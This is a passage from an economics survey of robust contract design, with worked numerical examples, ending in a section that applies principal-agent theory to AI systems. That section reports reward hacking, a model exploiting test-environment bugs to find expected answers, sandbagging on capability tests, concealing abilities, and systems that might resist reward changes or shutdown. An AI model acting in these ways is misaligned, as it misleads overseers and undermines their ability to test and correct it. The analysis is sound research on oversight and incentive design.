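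They admit that they cannot define simplicity in general, and that treating Myerson's independent case as simple is a controversial premise. Carroll's survey also contains evidence against the link between robustness and simplicity. It notes that max-min problems can have very complicated solutions, and that people often make real contracts robust by listing many contingencies. It also describes an auction from earlier work by Brooks and Du that has the best guarantee in its setting but allocates the good at random and sets payments by fairly complicated formulas.

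### Guarantees that collapse

The max-min principal assumes that the truth lies in her uncertainty set. *Robust Robustness* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2024) shows that her guarantee can disappear if she is even slightly wrong about where that set ends.

Suppose a seller knows only that the median of a buyer's possible valuations is 100. If she sets a price of 100, he buys with probability at least one half, so she is guaranteed 50. No other way of selling guarantees as much. But if the median is actually 99.9 and the buyer always values the good at 99.9, he never buys and she earns nothing. A price of 95 would guarantee only 47.5, but it would do so for any median of 95 or more.

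Ball and Kattwinkel call a guarantee robust if the expected payoff cannot fall far below it under priors close to the uncertainty set. Two priors are close if they give similar probabilities to similar states. Every guarantee is robust for some kinds of set, such as the set of all priors with a given mean, provided the mean is not at an extreme. Moving a small amount of probability brings a prior just outside this set into it, so the seller has already allowed for something almost as bad. The expected payoff can fall far below the guarantee under nearby priors if the set fixes the median, allows only certain states, or contains a single prior.

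The problem therefore extends beyond the max-min criterion, since a Bayesian's expected payoff and a limit on regret can collapse in the same way. Ball and Kattwinkel apply their test to the rule from *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, in which an agent proposes a project and a principal decides whether to approve it. If every project is worth at least 0.5 to the agent, on a scale from 0 to 1, the rule limits the principal's regret to a third, but if one project is worth slightly less than 0.5 to him, her regret can jump to 1.

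Uncertainty sets like Carroll's can fail, because they allow only technologies that contain the known actions. The 20 per cent share therefore has to be checked separately. The principal's payoff under it does drop abruptly, from 80 to about 64, when a costless action's output rises just above 80.

However, a small error cannot push her payoff far below 64. She keeps four times what the agent is paid, and his pay is at least his net gain. So under any technology, whether or not it contains the known work, her payoff is at least four times the most he can net. That amount changes only gradually with the technology. If the known work yields 99.9 instead of 100, he can net 15.98, so she is guaranteed 63.92. If there is a 1 per cent chance that he cannot do the known work at all, her expected payoff is at least 63.36.

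The bonus of 20 for an output of 100 or more fails this test. If the known work yields 99.9, it never qualifies for the bonus, so an agent with no other productive action stays idle and the principal's payoff drops from at least 64 to zero. The two contracts have the same guarantee, but only the share keeps most of it when the principal is slightly wrong about the known work. The share of 0.04 is as fragile as the bonus, because an agent whose only productive action costs 4.01 instead of 4 would not work.

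Larger errors can still greatly reduce the guarantee from the 20 per cent share. If a hidden action could give the agent a private benefit of up to 1, the guarantee would fall to 60, and it would reach zero if that benefit could be as large as 16.

### Choosing what to guard against

Ball and Kattwinkel also show that nearly any contract a Bayesian might choose is max-min optimal for some uncertainty set with more than one prior. If a contract is best under a particular prior, the set can consist of every prior under which the contract earns at least as much as it does under the original prior. The contract's guarantee is then its payoff under the original prior, and no other contract can guarantee more because none earns more under that prior. Calling a contract robust therefore means little unless the principal has independent reasons for her uncertainty set.

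Linear contracts can be optimal under two reasonable uncertainty sets even though the agent's optimal share of output differs greatly between them. Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, considers a principal who knows all the agent's actions and each action's cost to the agent and average output, but not how output varies around that average. A linear contract is again optimal, because the average pay for an action depends only on its average output.

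The proof is short when there is a single measure of output. Suppose output lies between 0 and 200. Any average in this range could come from a lottery that yields either 0 or 200. If all the agent's actions are such lotteries, only the contract's payments at 0 and 200 matter, so he responds as he would to the straight line through them. The straight line gives the same payoff under any other distributions with the same averages, so its guarantee is at least as high as the original contract's.

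Zuo extends the result to an agent who divides his effort among several tasks. Lotteries between two extremes are no longer enough for the proof, so Zuo looks for an action that a linear contract would induce and for which it pays exactly the most that the original contract could pay.

In the running example, suppose the known work yields 100 on average and the agent has no other productive action. A bonus of 4 for an output of 100 or more could fail completely. If the work yields 0 or 200 with equal probability, the bonus pays him only 2 on average, which does not cover his cost. A 0.04 share of output pays him 4 on average whatever the distribution, which guarantees the principal 96.

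| What the principal is unsure about | Best contract | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| What other actions the agent has | Share of 0.20 | 64 |
| What other actions he has, but each costs at least 2 per cent of its expected output | Share of 0.16 | 72 |
| What other actions he has, but all of them yield at least 90 | About 63 per cent of output above 90 | 91.4 |
| Only how output varies around its known average | Share of 0.04 | 96 |

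The share of 0.04 in the last row gives no protection against a hidden action. Before using the max-min criterion to set a share, the principal has to decide whether she is more worried about the agent's hidden actions or the variability of the work she already knows.

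## Criteria between the worst case and a single prior

Several criteria let a principal use a model of the agent without trusting it completely. A max-min principal ignores such a model, and a Bayesian principal has no protection if the model leaves something out.

### A partly trusted model

Suppose the principal gives weight $1-\varepsilon$ to a model in which the agent has only the known actions, and weight $\varepsilon$ to the worst case. She ranks contracts by

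$$(1-\varepsilon)\,V_P(w\mid\mathcal{A}_0)+\varepsilon\,V_P(w).$$

This is Gilboa and Schmeidler's criterion with the set of all priors that give the model a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$.

In the running example, a share $\alpha$ of at least 0.04 earns $100(1-\alpha)$ if the model is right and guarantees $(1-\alpha)(100-4/\alpha)$ if it is not. The weighted sum is

$$(1-\alpha)\left(100-\frac{4\varepsilon}{\alpha}\right),$$

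which is what the guarantee would be if the known work cost $4\varepsilon$ instead of 4. The best share is therefore $0.2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, as long as $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.04. Below that, she offers 0.04, the least that makes the agent work.

| Weight on the worst case | Best share | Payoff if there are no unknown actions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 96 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 93.7 | 34.4 |
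| 0.25 | 0.10 | 90 | 54 |
| 0.50 | 0.14 | 85.9 | 61.6 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 80 | 64 |

A linear contract is still best in this example. Maestri proves this by replacing any other contract with a linear one that pays the agent the same for the known work. The principal then earns the same if her model is right, and her guarantee is at least as high.

The principal has to choose $\varepsilon$. A firm with many similar agents could use the fraction of them who turned out to have hidden actions, without recording what those actions were. If the fraction is one in four, the firm offers a share of 0.1. This is still too cautious if most hidden actions do little harm, because the criterion assumes that each of these agents has the action that is worst for the contract on offer. A firm hiring a new kind of agent has no such record, and the share is sensitive to $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small.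 Raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.04 to 0.1 increases the share by more than half. A principal who revises her contract as noisy evidence comes in can also be dynamically inconsistent.

### Hurwicz's weight on the best case

In 1951 Leonid Hurwicz, who later studied the landlord's half share with Shapiro, proposed a rule for choosing without probabilities. The principal gives weight $h$ to a contract's best case and the rest to its worst:

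$$h\,\sup_{\mathcal{A}\in\mathcal{U}}V_P(w\mid\mathcal{A})+(1-h)\,\inf_{\mathcal{A}\in\mathcal{U}}V_P(w\mid\mathcal{A}).$$

In the running example, the best case is an agent who can produce 200 at no cost. The best share is 0.155 at $h=0.25$ and 0.115 at $h=0.5$. Once $h$ exceeds about 0.74, the principal pays nothing and hopes the agent will produce 200 anyway. As with regret, the best share depends on the highest possible output. If the agent could produce 400, the best share at $h=0.5$ would be about 0.09.

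Hurwicz's rule also weakens the case for linear contracts. The bonus of 20 ties with a share of 0.2 under the max-min criterion but has a better best case, so Hurwicz's rule ranks the bonus above that share whenever the best case gets any positive weight.

*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* presents a simplified version of Hurwicz's argument for judging an option only by its best and worst payoffs. The argument relies on two axioms that Milnor also used, symmetry and column duplication. Suppose one option pays 10, 0 and 0 in three states and another pays 0, 10 and 10. Each option pays the same in the last two states, so column duplication allows them to be merged. The first option then pays 10 and 0, the second pays 0 and 10, and they tie by symmetry. So two good states out of three are worth no more than one, and any option whose payoffs range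 from 0 to 10 ties with both of these options.

The same argument exposes a problem, because relabelling the states turns the first option into 0, 0 and 10, which is never better than 0, 10 and 10 and is worse in the middle state. Anyone who insists on preferring the second option has to give up one of Hurwicz's assumptions. The state the principal considers most likely is among the middle ones. Her payoff from an agent with only the known actions doesn't affect a contract's score, so Hurwicz's rule makes her more hopeful without using her model.

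### A penalty for distance from the model

The principal can also guard only against models close to her own. Carroll describes a result by Madarász and Prat for a seller whose model of her buyers is off by $\delta$. She can limit her loss to the order of $\sqrt{\delta}$ by rebating a small fraction of her profit to the buyer, as in the contracts that protect against small errors in the agent's costs.

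This approach needs a boundary between the models she guards against and those she ignores. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent replaced the boundary with a penalty that grows with distance from a reference model. If the reference model is a prior $\pi$ over technologies, a contract's value is

$$\min_{Q}\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[V_P(w\mid\mathcal{A})]+\theta\,D(Q\,\|\,\pi)\right\}=-\theta\ln\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[e^{-V_P(w\mid\mathcal{A})/\theta}\right].$$

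Here $Q$ is an alternative prior, and $D$ is relative entropy, a measure of how far $Q$ is from $\pi$. Economists call preferences of this form *multiplier preferences*. A very large $\theta$ makes the principal a Bayesian with prior $\pi$, and a small $\theta$ makes her cautious.

Suppose her reference model gives a 10 per cent probability to a free action that yields 60. A share of 0.04 earns her 96 without the free action and 57.6 with it, an average of about 92.2. A share of 0.1 earns her 90 in both cases, so a Bayesian chooses 0.04. With $\theta=100$, the value of the 0.04 share falls to 91.4, and she still chooses it. With $\theta=20$, its value falls to 86.8, and she offers 0.1 instead. At $\theta=20$, the $Q$ that minimises the expression for the 0.04 share gives the free action a probability of 43 per cent.

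In this example she never offers more than 0.1, however small $\theta$ is. Her reference model gives no probability to a free action that yields 80, so the relative entropy penalty is infinite for any model that gives such an action positive probability. The criterion therefore protects her against misjudging the probability of an action but not against failing to think of it. She also has no obvious way to choose $\theta$. It is measured in money, so if every payoff doubles, $\theta$ must double too for her choices to stay the same.

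*Robust Contracts in Continuous Time* (Miao and Rivera, 2016) applies this criterion to investors who finance an entrepreneur. The entrepreneur can shirk or divert cash for himself, and the investors see only the cash flow. They have a reference model of the cash flow but do not fully trust its figure for average growth, while the entrepreneur knows the true distribution.

Without this distrust, investors always expose the entrepreneur to just enough of the project's ups and downs to stop him from shirking, because more exposure makes a costly liquidation more likely. In the robust contract, they limit his exposure this way only when his expected future pay is low and liquidation is near. When his expected pay is high, they shift more of the uncertainty onto him, since he has no doubts about the model. Distrust of the model can therefore strengthen incentives in this contract, as it also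 does in the running example.

Such investors are hard to distinguish from investors who only dislike risk. The logarithmic formula above is also the value that a person with constant absolute risk aversion of $1/\theta$ places on an uncertain payoff. In a supplement to their paper, Miao and Rivera compare their solution with a model of risk aversion alone and find that the two are observationally equivalent in some cases.

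### Smooth ambiguity aversion

A principal may be indifferent to risk when she knows the technology but dislike being unsure which technology she faces. Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji model this with

$$\int\phi\bigl(V_P(w\mid\mathcal{A})\bigr)\,d\pi(\mathcal{A}),$$

where $\phi$ is an increasing, concave function. The concavity means that a gain in a good technology counts for less than an equal loss in a bad one.

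This can explain Ellsberg's choices without assuming the worst case. Suppose the subject thinks urn B holds either 40 or 60 black balls, with equal probability. A bet on black that pays \$100 is then worth \$40 or \$60 on average. If $\phi$ is the square root, she values the bet at about \$49.50, slightly less than the \$50 she would give for a bet on urn A. Under max-min, she would value the bet on urn B at \$40.

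If $\phi(x)=-e^{-x/\theta}$, the criterion ranks contracts exactly as the entropy penalty does when the reference prior is over technologies. *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) builds a model of decisions over time that allows for both approaches.

The principal now needs both a complete prior over technologies and a $\phi$, so every difficulty with the prior remains. It is also unclear why a risk-neutral firm should want a curved $\phi$. In the example with the free output of 60, a firm cautious enough to choose a share of 0.1 gives up about 2.2 per agent on average if its prior is correct.

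### Securing a guarantee first

Piotr Dworczak and Alessandro Pavan proposed a two-step rule in which the principal first keeps only the options with the highest guarantee, then uses her best-guess model to choose among them. They developed it for a person deciding what information to disclose. Pavan, in *Robust Contract Design*, applies it to a buyer who does not know a supplier's cost.

Suppose the buyer values $q$ units at $10q-q^2/2$. The supplier's cost per unit is between 2 and 4, and only he knows it. The buyer's best guess is that every cost in this range is equally likely. A Bayesian buyer would follow Baron and Myerson's rule and buy 8 units if the cost is 2, but only 4 units if it is 4. Buying less when the cost is high makes a low-cost supplier less tempted to overstate his cost.

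But if the supplier is in fact always expensive, buying 4 units earns the buyer 16, while buying 6 would earn 18. No rule guarantees more than 18, and many rules guarantee exactly that. The best of these rules under her model follows Baron and Myerson but never buys fewer than 6 units.

| Buying rule | Guarantee | Expected payoff under the buyer's model |
|---|---|---|
| Baron and Myerson's | 16 | 18.67 |
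| 6 units from every supplier | 18 | 18 |
| Baron and Myerson's, but at least 6 units | 18 | 18.33 |

The buyer gives up a third of a unit in expected payoff to raise her guarantee by 2. Pavan shows that a simple floor is always optimal if she is uncertain only about the distribution of costs. If she is also uncertain about demand, she may have to buy less from suppliers with intermediate costs, because otherwise she could buy too much and overpay when demand is low.

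The rule is less useful in Carroll's model, where often only one contract survives the first step, so the principal's model doesn't affect the choice. Pavan therefore also considers longer shortlists, which include every option whose guarantee is at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the highest.

In the running example, with $\gamma=0.9$ the principal can choose any share that guarantees at least 57.6. If she models the agent as having only the known actions, she picks the lowest such share, about 0.114. Accepting a 10 per cent lower guarantee raises her expected payoff under that model from 80 to 88.6. With $\gamma$ at about 0.84, she offers a share of 0.1, the same as a principal who gives a quarter of the weight to the worst case.

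The two criteria produce the same range of shares here but need different inputs. A principal with a loan to repay may know how much she must earn without having any idea how likely a hidden action is. Pavan also suggests that the floor could come from a supervisor who shares the principal's aims but does not trust her model.

### One family for max-min, regret and ratio

A principal who cannot choose between the max-min, regret and ratio criteria can treat them as versions of a single one. *Robust Auction Design with Support Information* (2023) introduced *$\lambda$-regret*, which compares the principal's payoff with a fraction $\lambda$ of the benchmark $B(\mathcal{A})$:

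$$R_\lambda(w)=\sup_{\mathcal{A}\in\mathcal{U}}\bigl(\lambda B(\mathcal{A})-V_P(w\mid\mathcal{A})\bigr).$$

When $\lambda=0$, the benchmark drops out, so minimising $R_\lambda$ maximises the guarantee. When $\lambda=1$, $R_\lambda$ is ordinary regret. The best guaranteed ratio is the largest $\lambda$ for which some contract keeps $R_\lambda$ at or below zero, because under that contract the principal always earns at least a fraction $\lambda$ of the benchmark.

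In the running example, with a benchmark that allows every contract, the best share is

$$\alpha=\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{1-\lambda}}$$

for $\lambda$ up to about 0.86, after which it falls back slightly to one half. It is 0.25 at $\lambda=0.37$, the best guaranteed ratio, and 0.4 at $\lambda=0.75$. So caring about missed opportunities raises the share above 0.2, while trusting a model with no hidden actions lowers it. Shares of 0.1 and 0.4 both guarantee 54, but the first earns 90 in the ordinary case and the second only 60.

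Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes (2024), in *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making*, ask how much a decision maker loses by picking the wrong one of these criteria. They study a seller who sets a price, possibly at random, for a buyer whose value lies between 0 and 1. The seller knows one or two facts about the distribution of values. They score each pricing rule on each of the three criteria as a percentage of the best achievable result, and take the lowest of the three scores. They also search for the rule with the highest such score. The table gives the worst results across a range of cases, such as known means from 0.1 to 0.9.

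| What the seller knows, besides the highest value | Max-min rule | Regret rule | Ratio rule | Best compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 58% | 44% | 68% | 92% |
| Mean and variance | 51% | 49% | 71% | 86% |
| Median | 34% | 0% | 41% | 61% |
| Lowest value | 33% | 0% | 31% | 58% |

The regret rule does badly because it often excludes low prices, so a buyer with a low value never buys. The compromise can score lower when the seller knows more, as it does when she learns the variance, because better information also raises the standard for each criterion. In particular cases, the compromise can do much better than its score in the table. With a known median of 0.6, it scores 98 per cent, while each of the other rules scores below 85.

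These results are for pricing, but the running example is similar. A share of 0.3 scores about 95 per cent on all three criteria, while the lowest score is 89 per cent for the max-min share and 72 per cent for the regret share. The principal can therefore avoid most of the disagreement between these criteria while giving up little on each. But all three are based on a worst case of some kind, so the compromise is still open to the objection that they neglect ordinary cases. When the agent has no hidden actions, the principal earns 70 with a share of 0.3, compared with 80 with the max-min share.

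### Evidence from past contracts

A principal can keep the max-min criterion and use evidence to rule out some technologies. In *Robust Contracts*, Antić and Georgiadis assume she has data on how the agent responded to earlier contracts. She knows the distribution of output under each contract, but not what any action costs him or what else he could have done. She then chooses the contract that maximises her worst-case profit across all the technologies that would explain his choices.

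A principal with data on only one contract should keep it, however odd its shape. Suppose the agent has always produced 100 under a share of 0.2. Since he chose to work, the work costs him at most 20, and it could cost exactly 20. Keeping the contract guarantees her 80, whereas he might stop working if she lowers the share, and she might pay more for the same output if she raises it.

This is more than the 64 that the same share guarantees in Carroll's model, because the agent has already had the chance to take a free action under this contract and produced 100 instead.

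Data on two contracts can sometimes support a new one. Suppose a bonus of 30 for an output of at least 100 led the agent to produce exactly 100, which left the principal 70. Under another contract, which paid 86 for an output of at least 100 and 90 for at least 150, he produced 150, which left her 60. He chose to produce 150 rather than 100 for an extra 4, so the extra work costs him at most 4.

Under Antić and Georgiadis's formula, the best contract now pays about 82 per cent of the first bonus plus 18 per cent of output, and guarantees about 80. In general, the optimal contract is either the most profitable one the principal has tried or a mixture of past contracts with one that gives the agent the whole output. If she has tried only two contracts and both were linear, the more profitable one is always best.

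They tested the method on an experiment by DellaVigna and Pope, in which online workers alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes. Each of the seven pay schemes had more than 500 workers. Workers with no incentive averaged 1,521 points. Piece rates from a thousandth to a tenth of a cent per point raised the average to between 1,883 and 2,175. Bonuses of 40 and 80 cents for reaching 2,000 points produced averages of 2,136 and 2,187.

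Antić and Georgiadis took each of the 127 nonempty subsets of the seven schemes as the principal's data and computed the best contract for it. The best contract was always the most profitable scheme in the subset. They suggest that this may explain why firms avoid experimenting with pay and stick to whatever has worked.

This is good evidence that the mixtures rarely help in a setting like this one, but weaker evidence that firms are right not to experiment. The calculation treats the measured averages as exact and leaves out differences between workers. More importantly, the max-min criterion does not include the value of what a firm might learn from a new scheme.

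A firm can learn more from the same kind of data if it assumes more. If it considers only linear contracts and assumes that output responds to the agent's share with a constant elasticity $e$, meaning that a 1 per cent higher share raises output by $e$ per cent, the best share is $e/(1+e)$. Antić and Georgiadis cite an estimate of about 1.2 for Uber drivers, which implies a share of about 55 per cent. This calculation makes full use of the data on drivers' behaviour, but it gives the firm no guarantee if the elasticity is different at shares it has not tried.

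### Learning from a first agent

The data in that model come from contracts that someone else has chosen. In *Robust Contracts with Exploration*, Liu (2022) asks what contract a principal should offer if she also wants to learn from it. The principal hires two agents in turn, and sees the output distribution and the cost of the first agent's action before she writes the second contract. What she can learn depends on how the agents' technologies are related.

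If the technologies are unrelated, the first agent's choice tells her nothing about the second, and she should offer the max-min share both times.

If the second agent can do everything the first could, and perhaps more, the principal adds the action she saw the first agent take to her list of known actions. Suppose the first agent, offered a share of 0.2, takes a free action that yields 90. The principal earns 72 in the first period, but she can then offer the second agent a tiny share and be guaranteed almost 90. Liu proves that linear contracts are optimal in both periods.

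If both agents have exactly the same technology, she can also learn from what the first agent did not do. Suppose he does the known work under a share of 0.2. He would have taken any free action with an expected output above 80, so no such action exists. Offering the second agent the same share therefore guarantees her 80 instead of 64.

In this case, the best second contract may be nonlinear if the first one was, for example by repeating the first contract with some extra compensation. But Liu shows that the principal does best overall by starting with a linear contract, and the best second contract is then linear too. With several known actions, this result requires a further condition on their costs.

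The higher guarantee holds only if the second agent has no options that the first agent lacked. If he might have even one, the guarantee from repeating 0.2 falls back to 64.

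## Whether worst-case design suits AI systems with unknown capabilities

Copies of one AI model come close to Liu's case in which both agents have identical technology, so a developer who watches one copy at work might learn what the others cannot do. But a new tool, a longer time limit or another round of training may add actions. Anyone who deploys such a system is therefore in much the same position as Carroll's principal, who knows some of what the agent can do but cannot list the rest.

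### A reward function as a contract

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function that scores what a system does, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this function to an employment contract. Both leave things out, because nobody can foresee every circumstance or express every aim in terms that a court or an algorithm can apply. When OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing video game, the system learned to circle the targets that earned points and never finished the race.

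An employee has his own interests, while an AI system has only the goal its designer gives it, so the comparison seems to fail in this respect. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that the stated reward almost always differs from what the designer values, so a system may do well on one and badly on the other. They call such a system *weakly strategic*. A *strongly strategic* system, which they treated as speculative in 2018, would also resist changes to its reward or evade shutdown.

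They also point out that law and custom fill the gaps in human contracts. A worker who earns a fee for each box he carries will walk around a vase in his path, even if his contract doesn't mention vases, but a robot that earns reward only for moving boxes will knock it over. An employer can therefore rule out many actions that a robot's designer cannot, so Carroll's very large uncertainty set may suit the robot better than the worker.

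*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes this earlier work as mostly conceptual and sets up an optimisation problem in which the language model is the agent. In other research, the agent is the company that sells access to the model. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) cites contracts by Saig and colleagues for a case like this, in which a provider that charges by the token (a short piece of text) chooses which model to run. Carroll's model applies to a company with little change, because a company wants money and pays its own costs, but applying it to a language model takes more care.

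### Known actions, pay and cost

Tests before deployment can establish some of an AI system's known actions. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) assumes that a system can hide an ability but cannot fake one. Passing a test therefore shows that the system has at least the ability tested, but failing does not show that it lacks the ability.

Even a pass can mislead if the test has flaws. METR (2026), which evaluates frontier AI systems, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exploited bugs in the test environment. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. This shows that the system can find such code, but not that it can do the intended work.

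Pay is harder to translate to AI systems. Carroll's principal gives the agent part of the output, whereas Bergemann and colleagues note that a designer can increase an AI system's reward without limit and without spending money. If reward is free, the principal keeps all the output, so a share $\alpha$ in the running example guarantees her the worst-case output, $100-4/\alpha$. This guarantee is 80 at a share of 0.2, 96 at a share of 1, and 99.6 if the reward is ten times the output. She no longer has a reason to stop at 0.2, although a reward proportional to output is still a sensible choice.

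Limited liability has no clear counterpart in training, because a designer can subtract reward as easily as add it. Without limited liability, a principal would sell the project to the agent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare such a sale to giving an AI system the true human utility function, which nobody knows how to write down.

The designer therefore has to reward a measurable score, which may differ from the output she cares about. Suppose the principal pays a human or a company 20 per cent of a score, and the agent has a free way to score 81 without producing anything. The agent would earn 16.2 this way, slightly more than the 16 from the known work, so he chooses it and the principal pays him for no output. The linear contract fails because the agent's pay and the principal's payoff no longer rise together. If she knows that true output is always at least half the score, the best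 share is about 14 per cent, which guarantees her about 26.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) treats this problem as one of multi-task agency, in which an agent neglects whatever its principal does not measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a teacher who earns more when test scores rise and so spends less time on creative problem-solving. Paying the teacher a fixed salary can be better. By the same reasoning, a designer may do better to weaken the reward for a measurable task than to strengthen it.

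A principal could also reward an AI system by continuing to use it. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) treats the future terms of the relationship as an incentive, and *Incentive-Responsive Agents* adds reputation and the system's memory. The latter paper also stresses that a contract works as an incentive only if the agent's policy can respond to it, and it measures that response instead of assuming it. A decision to keep or replace a system works like a bonus, but the principal could make the incentive linear by renewing with a probability proportional to output.

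The agent's cost may be its spending on computing. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), the agent secretly chooses which language model and how many tokens to use. In one experiment, the agent chose between two small models for mathematics problems and was trained to respond to different shares. The principal then tried 21 shares over 3,000 rounds and settled on one close to the theoretical best. The agent's behaviour was held fixed while the principal learned, so the experiment does not show how well this works when the agent is still changing.

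An AI agent may also choose an action slightly worse for itself than its best one. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025) assumes the agent takes the action that is worst for the principal among those within $\delta$ of the agent's best payoff. With a share of 0.2, the guarantee in the running example falls from 64 to $64-4\delta$. If $\delta=1$, the guarantee is 60, and the most the principal can raise it to is 60.3, by increasing the share to about 0.22. Small mistakes by the agent therefore lower this contract's guarantee only slightly.

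### When harmful actions are attractive

Large private benefits are a more serious problem, and Carroll warns against using his model when harmful actions could bring them. For an AI system, the equivalent is whatever its training has led it to pursue besides the reward offered. Bergemann and colleagues treat these preferences as unknown. If the principal cannot put a limit on them, no share guarantees her anything, and she may do better to restrict what the agent can do.

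They illustrate this with a system that can observe the right size for an action, a number between 0 and 1. The system prefers to exceed that number by a bias $b$, while the designer's loss is the square of the gap between the action and the right number. She cannot observe the right number, so she caps the action, for example with a spending limit. If she knows $b$, the best cap is $1-b$.

Now suppose she knows only that $b$ is between 0 and 0.5, and that the system can take any action. She can apply all three criteria to her choice of one fixed cap. The Bayesian in the table considers every bias in the range equally likely, and regret is relative to the best cap for the true bias.

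| Criterion | Cap | Expected loss if there is no bias | Expected loss if the bias is 0.5 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 0.50 | 0.042 | 0.083 | 0.042 |
| Minimax regret | 0.67 | 0.012 | 0.096 | 0.012 |
| Bayesian | 0.71 | 0.008 | 0.103 | 0.019 |

The expected loss from an unbiased system is about five times as large under the max-min cap as under the Bayesian cap, but the loss from the most biased system is about a fifth smaller. Under the max-min cap, the most biased system always chooses 0.5, so the designer gets no benefit from its information.

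Testing the system first may not help the designer choose. Suppose a weak system cannot go above 0.7 and has a bias of 0.1, while a strong one can go up to 1 and has a bias of 0.4. The designer would like to cap the strong one at 0.6 and let the weak one go up to 0.7. But the strong system could get the looser cap by deliberately failing the harder tests, a behavior called *sandbagging*.

Bergemann and colleagues prove that when bias rises with capability, the designer can do no better with test results than with a single cap. When bias falls with capability, she does as well as if she knew both bias and capability. They use a prior over capabilities and assume that the designer knows how bias varies with capability, which is a strong assumption for a new system.

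With better measurements, the designer may not need to choose a criterion. In another of their examples, a weak AI monitor observes a stronger system's bias and chooses that system's reward from a list the designer wrote. She can write the list so that the stronger system takes her preferred action whatever biases the two systems have.

A designer can also limit what an AI system learns. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a designer who asks an AI which patients to treat. The AI's goal is either to help her or to do harm, and she does not know which. A correct treatment has a payoff of 1 and an unnecessary one has a payoff of −1. Suppose a quarter of patients need treatment, and she gives the AI only an attribute that separates 1 per cent of patients from the rest. At worst, the AI can then cause that 1 per cent to be mistreated.

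In this example, giving the AI more information increases the best-case gain and the worst-case loss by the same amount. A designer who gives the worst case more than half the weight should therefore tell it nothing. This keeps her safe from the AI, but she also gets no useful advice from it.

### The argument from harmless origins

A critic can accept all this for AI systems that intend harm and still object to worst-case design for the rest. The critic would argue that these systems' unknown abilities are by-products of training, and that most have nothing to do with the principal's contract. Worst cases matter in chess or code-breaking because an opponent looks for them, whereas nobody chose these abilities to hurt the principal.

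The mistake in the second half of this argument is to treat a guarantee as a prediction. A share of 0.2 guarantees 64 whether an opponent, a training process or a lottery determined the agent's actions, but this does not imply that the principal should expect 64.

Where the abilities came from does affect whether the guarantee is worth the 16 that the principal gives up for it in the ordinary case. The guarantee is not worth that loss if harmful hidden actions are very unlikely. The critic therefore has to show that such actions are very unlikely, and the harmless origins of the abilities are not enough to show this.

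### Random actions and selection

An agent does not choose at random, even if chance determines which actions it can take. Suppose all the hidden actions are free, one in a thousand is a shortcut that yields 50, and the rest yield nothing. The principal offers either a bonus of 20 for any output of 50 or more, or a share of 0.2. The known work leaves the agent 16 under both contracts. The shortcut earns the agent 20 under the bonus but only 10 under the share, so the agent prefers it to the known work only under the bonus.

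| Number of hidden actions | Chance of at least one shortcut | Expected payoff under the bonus | Payoff under the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 79.5 | 80 |
| 100 | 10% | 75.2 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 48.4 | 80 |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 30.0 | 80 |

With 10,000 hidden actions, the agent almost certainly has a shortcut that nobody planted, and will take it under the bonus. Training can have the same effect when an algorithm tries many behaviours and reinforces those that score well. The boat learned to circle its targets because the reward favoured circling and the search came across it, with no adversary involved.

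However, the agent chooses the action that pays it most, which is not always the worst one for the principal. When the contract pays the agent a share of output, the best-paid free action is also the most productive. Suppose instead that each hidden action is free and yields a fixed amount, with every amount between 0 and 100 equally likely. The table gives the principal's expected payoff under three shares.

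| Number of hidden actions | Share of 0.04 | Share of 0.10 | Share of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.0 | 90.0 | 80.0 |
| 1 | 48.0 | 82.8 | 78.4 |
| 10 | 87.3 | 82.1 | 75.1 |
| 100 | 95.0 | 89.1 | 79.2 |

The max-min share is not the best of the three in any row. Its worst case requires the best hidden action to yield just over 80, which becomes less likely when there are many hidden actions, because some will probably yield much more. With ten or more hidden actions, a share of 0.04 is enough, since the agent nearly always has a free action almost as productive as the known work.

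So the critic has a good argument against paying as much as 20 per cent, but not against paying a share instead of a bonus. Both calculations assume that the principal pays for true output. If she pays for a score that contains errors, an agent that picks the highest-scoring of many actions will tend to pick one with a large error, and a linear contract does not prevent this.

### Concealed abilities

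The harmless-origins argument also assumes that the agent does not influence what the principal believes about its abilities. Deng and Li (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts*, study an agent who decides which actions to reveal before the principal writes the contract. The principal assumes the revealed actions are the only ones and chooses the best contract for them. For example, a software developer might hide a faster way of working until the client has agreed to a price.

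If the principal cannot verify costs, the agent can take the entire surplus. In the running example, it could claim that the known work costs 100 instead of 4. If the principal believes this, she is willing to pay 100 for an output of 100. The agent does the work at its true cost and keeps 96, while she gets nothing.

Deng and Li contrast this principal with Carroll's, who knows that her list of the agent's actions is incomplete. But knowing this does not protect her if the agent overstates the cost of the work. If the agent claims a cost of 90, the max-min contract gives the agent a share of about 0.95 and leaves her about 5. A principal who trusted the list would pay 90 and keep 10. The max-min principal pays more to protect herself against other hidden actions, and a higher claimed cost makes that protection more expensive.

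When the principal can verify costs, the agent has to incur any cost it claims. An AI agent could still spend extra tokens to make a task look expensive, but it would bear their cost. Deng and Li prove that the agent can nevertheless secure at least $1/e$ of the largest possible surplus, about 37 per cent. The principal's share can be arbitrarily small, unless she knows a limit on how much the average output of the productive actions varies.

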